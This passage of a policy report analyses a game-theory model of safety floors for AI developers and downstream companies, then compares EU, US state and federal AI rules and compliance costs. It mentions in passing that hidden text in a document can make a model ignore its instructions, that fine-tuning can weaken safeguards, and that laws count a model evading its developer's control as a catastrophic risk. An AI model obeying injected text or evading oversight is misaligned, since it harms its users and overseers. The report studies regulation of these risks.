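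The downstream company loses nearly all its profit in the second row partly because the calculation leaves out performance. If the companies also earn money by improving performance, on the same terms and without adding to the cost of safety, each starts with a profit of 0.375. The floor of 0.49 then cuts the downstream company's profit by almost half, to about 0.19, but the company is in much less danger of leaving the market.

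### Why two floors can help both companies

A floor of 0.5 for the developer alone raises final safety to 0.75. The downstream company still adds 0.25, and its profit rises because it starts from a safer model. The developer pays for the improvement and loses a third of its profit. In this example, any binding floor for the developer alone would reduce its profit, since it had already chosen the most profitable level.

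With floors for both, each company earns 0.25, compared with 0.1875 without a rule. Both prefer this outcome, but they need a rule to reach it because the downstream company would gain by breaking a voluntary agreement. Suppose they agree that the developer will reach 0.5 and the downstream company will then reach 1. Once the developer has invested, the downstream company earns 0.3125 if it stops at 0.75 and only 0.25 if it continues to 1. The developer can foresee that this would leave it with 0.125, so it invests only 0.25.

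The paper calls a rule that solves this problem a commitment device. If the downstream company has to reach 1, the developer can invest more without worrying that its partner will stop early. Both companies would be willing to pay up to the extra profit the rule gives them, which totals 0.125 in the example.

The paper likens the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a standard game theory problem in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the usual version, which Yildirim describes, neither knows what the other will choose. Here the downstream company moves second, so it does know, and the problem is instead that its promise isn't binding.

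A legislature that set low safety floors for both companies in order to be even-handed could make products less safe than if it had not regulated at all. For example, with floors of 0.1 for the developer and 0.45 for the downstream company, the developer does only the minimum and the product ends at a safety level of 0.45, below the unregulated level.

### How widely the results hold

Two theorems cover the full game, in which companies invest in both performance and safety. Both assume quadratic costs and depend on how each kind of investment affects the cost of the other. For instance, better training data might improve both performance and safety, while a cautious filter might make a tool safer but less useful.

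The first theorem shows that a safety floor can backfire. If both companies would invest in some safety and some performance without a rule, then there is a floor for the downstream company alone, just below the unregulated level of final safety, that makes the product less safe. The June 2025 text instead puts this floor just below the developer's own safety level. This appears to be a slip, because that level is 0.25 in the example, and the downstream company would exceed such a floor whatever the developer did.

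Suppose that reaching a performance level *a* and a safety level *b* from zero costs *a*² + *b*² + 2*kab*, and that the market pays the same for each. Work on one makes the other more expensive if *k* is positive and cheaper if *k* is negative. The condition about investment then holds, and the theorem applies, whenever *k* is below 1 for both companies. If safety and performance interfere more strongly, the market may reward performance alone. No company would then be investing in safety, so a rule would have no safety investment to reduce.

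According to the second theorem, slightly higher floors can increase both safety and the two companies' profits. The developer's floor goes just above its unregulated level, and the downstream company's floor rises by twice as much, so the two share the extra work equally. In the example, floors of 0.26 and 0.52 raise each company's profit from 0.1875 to 0.1924. The theorem doesn't cover markets in which safety and performance strongly reinforce each other. Companies in those markets may already have enough reason to invest in both, and a rule that raised safety further might reduce their profits.

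The two theorems prove that harmful and helpful floors exist in a large class of games, but they don't establish how large the effects are or how wide a range of floors produces them. The authors leave this for further work, along with whether the results hold for other kinds of cost.

### What the simulations add

Some floors still backfire when the companies can change how they share revenue. The authors solved 49,686 versions of the two-attribute game, combining 507 pairs of floors with 98 ways of splitting the revenue. The companies learn the rule, agree on a split and then invest. The authors tried three standards for a good bargain: the largest total profit, the largest product of the two profits, and the largest profit for whichever company earns less. With each standard, some floors backfired and a cluster of others raised both companies' profits. Total profit was highest with floors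 of 0.5 and 1, the same pair as in the table.

The many games all use the same costs and market prices, assume no interaction between safety and performance, and differ only in the floors and the split. They cover one hypothetical market thoroughly but give no estimate of how often a real law would backfire.

Bargaining can still change how much harm a weak floor does. In the safety-only example, suppose the companies know about the floor of 0.49 and split revenue to maximize their total profit. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and raises safety to 0.245, almost as much as it would without a rule. Final safety again falls to 0.49, but each company spends only about 0.06, and the downstream company breaks even. The developer's complete withdrawal in the table therefore depends on the companies being unable to renegotiate.

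The range of harmful floors also depends on the developer's share of revenue. If the developer receives only a tenth, it has little to gain from free-riding, and the harmful floors run only from 0.475 to 0.5. A tool whose price mostly pays for medical software and support, with a small fee for the underlying model, would be closer to this case than to an equal split.

### Buyers, enforcement and other companies

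For a floor to backfire, buyers must also be willing to pay more for safer products. If hospitals paid nothing extra for a safer tool, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, and even a low floor would be an improvement. If they paid a fifth as much for safety as in the example, the tool's safety level without a rule would be 0.1 instead of 0.5, and only floors between 0.075 and 0.1 would reduce it. Hospitals that rarely test their tools may pay little for safety they cannot see, which would leave less reason to fear that a modest rule will reduce safety.

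A rule that benefits both companies isn't necessarily good for everyone else. Profit in the game is revenue minus the cost of investment. It excludes the cost of running a regulator, and injuries to patients affect it only through what hospitals will pay. A strict rule that reduces both companies' profits could still be worthwhile if it prevents enough harm.

The game also requires perfect enforcement. The paper describes strict penalties for breaking a rule, and in its equations a company can only comply or leave the market. If a regulator can instead test the finished product but cannot find out what the developer did, it may announce floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the downstream company, but it can enforce only the second. The developer then behaves as if only the downstream company had a duty, and the downstream company again makes no profit. The developer's floor works as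 a commitment only if an inspector can check it separately.

Most of the analysis assumes only one company at each stage. The authors say that competition between developers, or between companies in the same market, might change the results. For instance, a supplier might not cut back on safety if the tool company could switch to a safer model. The authors also note that other contracts could work better than a fixed share of revenue. A contract that required both companies to reach set safety levels could have the same effect as legal floors for both, if a court could enforce it.

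The paper includes one illustration with a single developer and three downstream markets, such as healthcare, law and finance. Setting the same floor for the three downstream companies made all three products less safe. A floor for the developer alone made all three slightly safer, and floors at both levels kept that gain while making the least safe product safer still.

Rules often cover just one sector. The model's formula for several markets shows that such a rule can lower safety in the sectors it doesn't cover. Suppose three downstream companies each have the same costs, prices and equal split as in the table. With no rule, the developer brings safety to 0.75, because it now earns revenue from three products, and each product ends at 1. If a rule then sets a floor of 0.99 on the medical product alone, the developer cuts its own level to 0.5, since the medical company will make up the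 difference there. The medical product falls to 0.99, but the legal and financial products, which have no floor, fall to 0.75. A medical regulator that looked only at its own products would miss most of this harm. Raising the floor to 1.1 would make the medical product safer but leave the other two at 0.75.

This calculation assumes the developer supplies the same model to every market. If it could sell a safer version to the markets that wanted one, the loss outside medicine would be smaller.

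The formal model also simplifies by assuming that the downstream company can only add to the safety it receives. The paper acknowledges that adapting an AI model can damage its safeguards, especially when its weights are public. The downstream company might then spend some of its effort repairing damage it caused, and a good starting level of safety from the developer would be worth less.

### From safety to the cost of assessment

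The game models how safe a product is but leaves out the work of assessing it. Each company in the game knows the safety level at every stage without running a test or reading a model card. Real tool companies have to pay for much of this knowledge and cannot get all of it. The game therefore cannot be used to value disclosure. Laufer writes that it does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should choose audits, liability, taxes or something else.

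The model can still apply to assessment if testing works like the safety investment in the formulas, so that the developer's testing reduces what the downstream company must do to meet its own duty. This is plausible for inherited risk but much less so for context-specific testing. For example, a rule that requires hospitals to test a tool on their own records does not let the developer drop any of its own testing.

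The game also fits only if buyers pay more for a better-tested product and the law sets a minimum amount or quality of testing that a regulator can check. A duty to publish results sets no such minimum. A duty on deployers alone, such as New York City's rule for employers that use automated hiring tools, fits only if the developer shares in the revenue and would have tested more without the duty.

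A rule can backfire even when the downstream company is bad at testing. Suppose that each improvement costs the downstream company ten times as much as it would cost the developer. With no rule, the developer reaches a safety level of 0.25 and the final product reaches 0.275. With a floor of 0.2 for the downstream company alone, the developer drops to 0.1, the lowest level at which its partner can comply without losing money. The product's safety falls to 0.2, while total spending rises from about 0.07 to 0.11 because the work has moved away from the developer, the least-cost avoider.

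The model could represent disclosure as a reduction in the downstream company's costs. Suppose that good documentation from the developer halves the cost of each improvement in the original example. The downstream company then adds 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the product reaches 0.75 without a floor. The company's spending doubles, from 0.0625 to 0.125, because safety is now a better investment. Both companies also earn more, so the developer would have a reason to supply the documentation voluntarily if the costs and risks of disclosure were small.

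## What the rules require of developers and of deployers

Existing rules divide the work of assessment differently. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers of models, on the companies that turn models into products, and on deployers. California, New York and Illinois regulate only the developers of models trained with the most computing power, while the US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. A hospital that buys a finished notes tool gets little directly from any of these rules, because most of the required documents go to regulators, the tool's maker or the general public.

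### What every developer must document in the EU

The AI Act covers general-purpose models as well as the products built on them. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was already above the calculation threshold.

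Article 53 requires the developer to write a technical file for regulators, documentation for companies that build on the model, and a public summary of the training content. The developer also needs a policy for complying with copyright law. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the regulators' file, and Annex XII lists the minimum contents of the documentation for companies.

| Information | Regulators, on request | Companies building on the model | The public |
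|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable uses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Design and number of weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum size of input | Not listed | Yes | No |
| Data used in training and testing | Yes | Yes, including type and origin | Summary of training content only |
| Computing power and energy used in training | Yes | Not listed | No |
| Test results | Yes | Not listed | No |

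The limit on input size matters to a hospital because a similar limit made the San Diego tool leave out whole notes. Annex XII requires the developer to tell the tool company about the limit, but nobody has to tell the hospital.

The list of information that developers must give downstream companies does not include test results. Article 53 does require, in general terms, that the documents give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own legal duties. A company building a tool on the model could argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without knowing how often the model invents facts. The developer could reply that a written description is enough. The Act also allows the developer to protect trade secrets.

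For most general-purpose models, Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to describe their testing and its results to regulators, but it doesn't specify which tests to run. A developer that tested very little would have to disclose that, but it would not have broken any rule about the amount of testing.

Developers do not have to prepare the regulators' file or the downstream documents for a model released under a free and open-source licence, if its weights and basic technical information are public. They must still provide the public summary and the copyright policy. The exemption makes some sense because anyone can examine an open model. However, a small tool company may choose an open model because it has little money, and it will then have to do more of the assessment itself or rely on the model card.

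### Models with systemic risk

The Act also requires developers to test models with "systemic risk", the risk that the most capable models could cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also designate a model for other reasons, including its number of business users, and a developer can try to show that a model above the threshold does not belong in the group.

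Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay;
- protect the model against theft and other security breaches.

Article 55 requires developers to reduce risk, which makes it the closest thing in EU law to a minimum safety standard for them, though it sets no numerical threshold that a model must meet. The open-source exemption does not apply to the models that Article 55 covers.

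Most of this testing looks for dangers such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. A developer can comply fully without testing the model on summarising a patient's record. Some of the work will still be useful to a hospital, for instance if adversarial testing shows that text hidden in a document can make the model ignore its instructions. But under the Act, the detailed results go to regulators, and the tool company has no explicit right to them.

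The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the rules for models. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, did not begin until 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

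### The code of practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and a developer could interpret them in many ways. In July 2025 the Commission therefore published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the law, while others have to show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the early signatories. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

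The transparency chapter includes a standard form that marks each piece of information as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. If a downstream company needs more information than the form provides to understand the model or comply with the Act, a signatory should supply it within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. This is probably the most useful provision in the EU's model rules for the company that makes the notes tool, which could ask whether the developer has tested the model on very long documents and what happened.

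The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories write a framework explaining how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and they give the AI Office a report on each model by the time of its release. They also commit to using independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified after a proper search. They publish summaries of the framework and the reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

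A hospital therefore benefits from the code only if the tool company asks the right questions and passes on the answers. This could still be efficient, since it takes less work for a few tool companies to read the documents than for hundreds of deployers to do so. But the code does not require tool companies to tell their customers what they learn.

### When a company that adapts a model becomes its provider

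A tool company can take on a developer's duties by changing the model or by using a system for a purpose the Act treats as high-risk.

According to the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties as a provider then cover only the modification.

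Few tool companies will come close to the threshold. Suppose the original training took 3 × 10^25 calculations, making the threshold 10^25. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word. Further training of a model with 100 billion weights on a billion tokens of medical notes would therefore take about 6 × 10^20 calculations, less than one ten-thousandth of the threshold. Yet such training can weaken a model's safeguards, as Williams and colleagues warned. The rule spares small companies a heavy burden, but it also means that the duties for models don't cover some risky changes.

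Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one that is already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a deployer that buys a general office assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants may legally become the provider of a high-risk hiring system, with a provider's duty to test it.

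In that situation the original supplier must cooperate with the new provider and give it the necessary information and technical access. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Such a statement is easy to add to a contract, so many suppliers will probably include it. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

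### What deployers must do

Most of the Act's duties for deployers apply only when they use a high-risk system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams, or helps decide whether someone gets a loan. Some AI in regulated products also counts, including safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

The notes tool may not count as high-risk. Summarising a patient's record is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, though emergency triage is. The tool would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs outside approval, which depends on what its maker says it is for and how it works. Two hospitals with similar tools could therefore have quite different legal duties.

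The company that sells a high-risk system does most of the required assessment. It must manage risks, test the system before sale, and give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known limitations and the circumstances in which it could cause harm. These instructions are much closer to what a hospital or employer needs than anything in Annex XII. The seller checks its own compliance for most listed uses, but an independent body assesses medical devices that need outside approval.

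Article 26 requires the deployer to:

- follow the instructions and appoint competent people to oversee the system;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, report serious incidents, and stop using it if it appears to present a risk;
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

An employer must also tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people when such a system helps make certain decisions about them. The article does not expressly require deployers to test the system on their own data before relying on it. An employer that follows the instructions, checks its inputs and monitors the results could comply without a trial on past applications. The Act mostly leaves deployers to decide how much to test a system in the setting where they will use it.

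Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use a system from the list of high-risk uses. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, banks that assess people's creditworthiness, and insurers that price life or health cover. The assessment describes who will be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. The deployer sends the result to a national authority. A private employer that sorts CVs would usually not have to carry out this assessment.

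These assessments draw on the seller's instructions, so their quality depends on the seller's testing. A bank can describe its loan applicants better than any seller can, but it will struggle to estimate the risk of an error that the seller has never measured.

### What a deployer can demand before the postponed duties begin

The EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules. The European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for an amendment that delays some duties and simplifies others (*AI Act* press release, 2026). Rules for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models in force.

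For 16 months, then, the Act imposes enforceable duties on the developer of a model but does not yet require a company that builds a hiring tool on it to test the tool or give employers instructions. Judging by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's game, this is less risky than starting with the downstream company. The comparison fits Article 55 better than Article 53, which requires documents but sets no level of safety.

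The rights of a deployer during this period depend on how it obtained the tool:

1. A hospital that buys a finished tool cannot demand the Annex XII documents from the model's developer. They are for companies that integrate the model into a system.
2. A hospital that builds its own tool on a general-purpose model, and uses it under its own name, is itself such a company. It can ask for the Annex XII documents, and it can complain to the AI Office if the developer refuses.
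3. A hospital that subscribes to the developer's own chatbot is a deployer again. The developer then provides both the model and the system, and owes the hospital no Annex XII documents.

In the first and third cases the hospital can use whatever the developer has published, including the summary of training content. Data protection law also requires a supplier that processes patient data on a hospital's behalf to provide the information needed to show that it handles the data properly, and to allow audits. That would help a hospital find out where its records go, but not how often the model's summaries are wrong.

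A hospital has to get everything else through its contract with the tool company. It could require the company to obtain the Annex XII documents, pass on the parts that affect clinical use, and supply the accuracy figures that the high-risk rules would require. The postponement doesn't prevent this. A large hospital group may get these terms, particularly if the company will have to produce the same material by 2028. A single clinic will probably have to accept the company's standard terms.

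The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If an employer buys a hiring tool in mid-2027, its supplier might never have to make that version comply, so the contract should specify what happens when the new duties start.

### Three American states

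The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts nearly 1,200 AI bills introduced in US states and 150 enacted. Only three of the resulting laws impose broad safety duties on the developers of the most advanced models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three, which all rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports.

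The three state laws use the same thresholds. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which KPMG (2026) reports are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 calculations would therefore fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules but none of the state laws, even if many American hospitals used it.

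California's law came first, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a transparency report. According to Brookings, a research institute in Washington, the report covers the model's capabilities, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of catastrophic risk assessments. Smaller developers above the training threshold must publish basic facts about their models but not the risk assessments.

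A developer must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These penalties may matter less to a large developer than the EU's fines, which are based on a percentage of revenue, though penalties for multiple violations can add up.

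SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk and then follow that explanation, but it sets no fixed list of tests. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the reasoning is that AI changes too quickly for legislators to fix good methods in advance, so the state trusts developers to design them, requires evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check it. The drawback is that a developer can limit its obligations by promising little, though publishing a thin framework could damage its reputation.

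New York first passed a more demanding bill, then rewrote it to resemble California's law. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the differences "minor but meaningful". Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

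Illinois will require large developers to get an independent audit every year, a requirement that New York dropped during negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law's whistleblower protections and a duty to make disclosures to the state take effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties on 1 January 2028.

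The auditor will check whether a developer has followed its own framework. An audit could therefore confirm that a company ran every test it promised without establishing that these were the right tests. That confirmation would still be useful, because outsiders usually cannot check whether the tests were run.

### What American customers receive

The state laws deal with catastrophic risk, which California defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition would not cover a model that sometimes leaves allergies out of discharge summaries, even if the errors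 harmed many patients in different hospitals.

These laws do not require developers to give customers documents comparable to those in the EU's Annex XII. In advice to businesses on the Illinois law, the law firm Thompson Coburn suggests using the transparency reports, audit summaries and incident disclosures that developers will publish. A bank might learn from a transparency report that a developer does not intend its model for credit decisions, or from an incident report that there was a security breach. It would not learn from either how accurately the model reads the bank's loan applications.

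The laws may create work for customers. Thompson Coburn expects developers to add new duties to customers' contracts, such as using the model only for disclosed purposes, reporting misuse and cooperating with audits. A hospital's staff might then spend time collecting reports for the developer. This form of pass-through could be worthwhile if the developer uses the reports to fix faults.

Another law firm, Akerman, compares the Illinois law with securities law. The state makes developers publish information and leaves others to judge which models are good. The comparison holds for the method but is weaker for the content. Company accounts report what investors most want to know, whereas the Illinois disclosures cover catastrophic risk, and most hospitals and employers have more ordinary worries.

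### Colorado's different approach

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, was much closer to what deployers need. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, including those on jobs, loans, housing and health care, and it aimed mainly to prevent discrimination. It had no threshold for computing power, so it could apply to a small company with a modest hiring tool.

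As enacted, the law required the developer of such a system to describe to deployers the system's intended and harmful uses, its training data in summary, its known limitations, and how the developer had tested it for performance and discrimination. The developer also had to supply whatever else the deployer needed for its impact assessment. If the developer learned that its system had caused discrimination, it had to tell the attorney general and its known customers within 90 days.

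Deployers were to run a risk-management programme, carry out an impact assessment at least once a year, and notify the people affected. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from most of these duties. An employer would have received test evidence from the seller and then used its knowledge of its own applicants, the division of labour that Raman and colleagues recommended for fairness.

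Legislators postponed the start of Colorado's 2024 law from February to June 2026, and Akerman, comparing it with the Illinois law of July 2026, describes it as something the state "had attempted". The 2024 text is therefore safer to read as an example of how a rule can direct information to deployers than as a guide to what Colorado currently requires.

### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Later reports list SpaceX instead of xAI.

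Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan that centres on internal controls and independent audits, and calls the approach self-regulatory. The accord at first had no deadlines. The companies agreed some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets them out:

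| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for technical controls on safety |
| 31 January 2027 | Put basic company standards for these controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying |

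The commitments set a deadline for hiring the auditors but, as Stan notes, none for finishing the audits. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that none of the dated commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or show them to customers, and that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

The accord could still lead to more checking than the state laws do in the near term, because its auditors should be in place a year before the Illinois audit duty begins. A company that publicly promises the president an audit also has some reason to carry it out. But the companies choose their own auditors, and the accord does not bind developers that did not sign it. Deployers cannot enforce the accord and have no right to a copy of anything produced under it.

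### Bills in Congress

A federal disclosure law would apply to developers whatever state they operate in. In September 2026, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two Democrats and two Republicans, introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act (Targeted News Service, 2026). The bill, which has not become law, would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026).

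The same four senators had earlier written a letter about model cards and system cards, which they called "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". Senator Katie Britt's office published an extract in which the senators argue that such reports help outside evaluators, organisations and consumers, and that companies must keep them up to date. The comparison slightly overstates how standardised the reports currently are. A nutrition label has a fixed format and standard units, so shoppers can compare two products, whereas developers choose which tests go into a system card.

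A House bill, H.R. 8094, would more directly help hospitals find the original developer's disclosures. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a model built on top of a covered model would have to link to the original model's disclosures. A hospital could then follow those links, provided that the tool company told it which model the product used.

Another proposal, a Senate draft, could remove the state duties altogether. It would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Its effect on deployers would depend on whether it kept the public reports that state laws require. Federal testing before release might prevent a disaster, but a hospital would learn little about a model if it were told only that the government had not blocked it.

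*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks despite these political disputes. If Congress follows that consensus, a federal law will mostly require developers to tell the public how they handle catastrophic risks. Deployers would still need other rules, or better contracts, to learn about everyday errors. The United States already has narrower rules of that kind for some hospital software and for hiring tools in New York City.

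### Who tests, who discloses and who checks

| Rule and start date | Who must test | Who discloses, and to whom | Who checks | What the deployer still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, all general-purpose models: August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Nobody has to run set tests | The developer: to regulators on request, to companies building on the model, and a training summary to the public | The AI Office | Get information through the tool company; test the product in context; monitor it |
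| EU, models with systemic risk: same dates | The developer | As above, plus incident reports to regulators | The AI Office; also outside evaluators for most models under the code of practice | The same, since the tests mostly concern large-scale dangers |
| EU, high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | The company that provides the system | That company: instructions and accuracy figures to deployers | The provider itself for most listed uses; an outside body for many products; national authorities | Oversee and monitor the system, keep logs, and sometimes assess effects on rights; decide how far to test in context |
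| California's SB 53: 1 January 2026 | A large developer, as its own framework provides | The developer: frameworks and reports to the public, incidents to the state | State authorities, with no compulsory audit | Nearly all testing for ordinary errors, and all monitoring |
| New York's RAISE Act: 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office, with no compulsory audit | The same as in California |
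| Illinois's SB 315: 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Much as in California | The developer: frameworks and audit summaries to the public, other disclosures to the state | An independent auditor every year, and the state | The same as in California |
| Colorado's SB 24-205, as enacted in 2024 | The developer had to document its testing; the deployer had to assess impact every year | The developer: uses, limits and test methods to deployers | The attorney general | Run a risk programme, assess impact and notify the people affected |
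| White House accord: first deadlines 31 December 2026 | An internal team at each signatory monitors safety | No dated commitment to disclose audit findings to anyone outside | An auditor that the company hires | Everything it would do without a rule |

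## What assessment costs and who pays the bill

Official estimates of the cost of AI rules mostly cover what companies spend to comply. They leave out what deployers spend investigating a model when its developer tells them nothing, which made up most of the bill in the example with 500 deployers. Prices for individual tests are more concrete, but they usually cover only running the test, not the expert work of designing it and interpreting the result.

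### The European estimates of 2021

Most arguments about the cost of the EU's AI Act go back to one study for the European Commission. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated the cost of the rules then planned for high-risk systems. Their standard case was a system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks each requirement would create, used standard German government tables to estimate how long each task would take, and valued that time at €32 an hour. They then added the cost of extra staff and outside services.

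| Requirement | Yearly cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

One study put the total cost of complying with the EU AI Act at about 17% of a system's development cost, and critics of the Act soon cited the figure. CEPS (2021), the Brussels institute whose researchers led the study, replied that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, which it assumed were a tenth of all AI systems. Even for those systems, only a company that didn't already meet any of the requirements would pay the full amount.

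The cost to small companies was also disputed. The Center for Data Innovation (2021) argued that the Act's requirements would be expensive. According to Tech Monitor, it estimated that a business with up to 50 employees could pay as much as €400,000 for one high-risk product that needed a quality management assessment. A quality management system is a company's documented procedures for checking its own work. The €400,000 is close to the sum of Renda and colleagues' highest estimate for setting one up, €330,000, and €71,400 for a year's maintenance. But they also cite an expert who expected a company with 100 employees to pay €80,000 to €160,000, so €400,000 looks too high for a company half that size. The Commission also rejected the €400,000 figure.

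The Commission's estimate was much lower than 17%. It reasoned that a competent company would test its product for accuracy even without a law, so it left out the €10,733. It treated human oversight as a running cost for the deployer, and assumed that companies would do about a third of the remaining work anyway. This left €6,000 to €7,000 per system for the developer and €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the deployer. A table published with the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* lists both amounts under "businesses", although different businesses pay them. The Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, issued a negative opinion on a draft.

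For the whole EU, the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) forecast compliance costs of €100 million to €500 million by 2025. Checking compliance could add 2% to 5% of investment in high-risk AI. Such totals are very uncertain because they depend on how many AI systems there will be. Renda and colleagues estimated that number by dividing forecasts of AI spending by €170,000. One market research firm expected worldwide spending of €301 billion in 2025, and another expected €144 billion.

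None of these figures covers the duties that Articles 53 and 55 now place on developers of general-purpose models, because legislators added those duties later. The calculation is also based on a €170,000 system, not a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The 2021 estimates are therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of paperwork for a modest hiring tool, but not to what OpenAI or Google spends on assessing a leading model.

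### The cost that the forecasts leave out

Renda and colleagues wrote that if a company buys an AI system and builds it into a product, it would be cheaper for the system's developer to get a certificate once, because other customers may buy the same system and would otherwise duplicate the work. They did not estimate the saving. Instead, they assumed that companies would pass the costs on until developers, deployers and end users each paid an equal share.

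According to an analysis for the UK government, the European work counted only compliance costs, so it couldn't show how much of these costs companies would pass on to consumers, or whether small companies would suffer more than large ones.

Deployers could save a lot compared with what the developer spends. Suppose a developer spends €6,500 on the Commission's version of the requirements, which equals 203 hours of work at €32 an hour. If ten deployers use the system, the duty pays for itself once it saves each of them about 20 hours, after subtracting the time they spend reading the documents. With 100 deployers, two hours each is enough. A hospital could easily lose that much time repeatedly asking its vendor for basic information, but the duty saves no time for a hospital that would never have asked.

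### Later estimates in Europe and California

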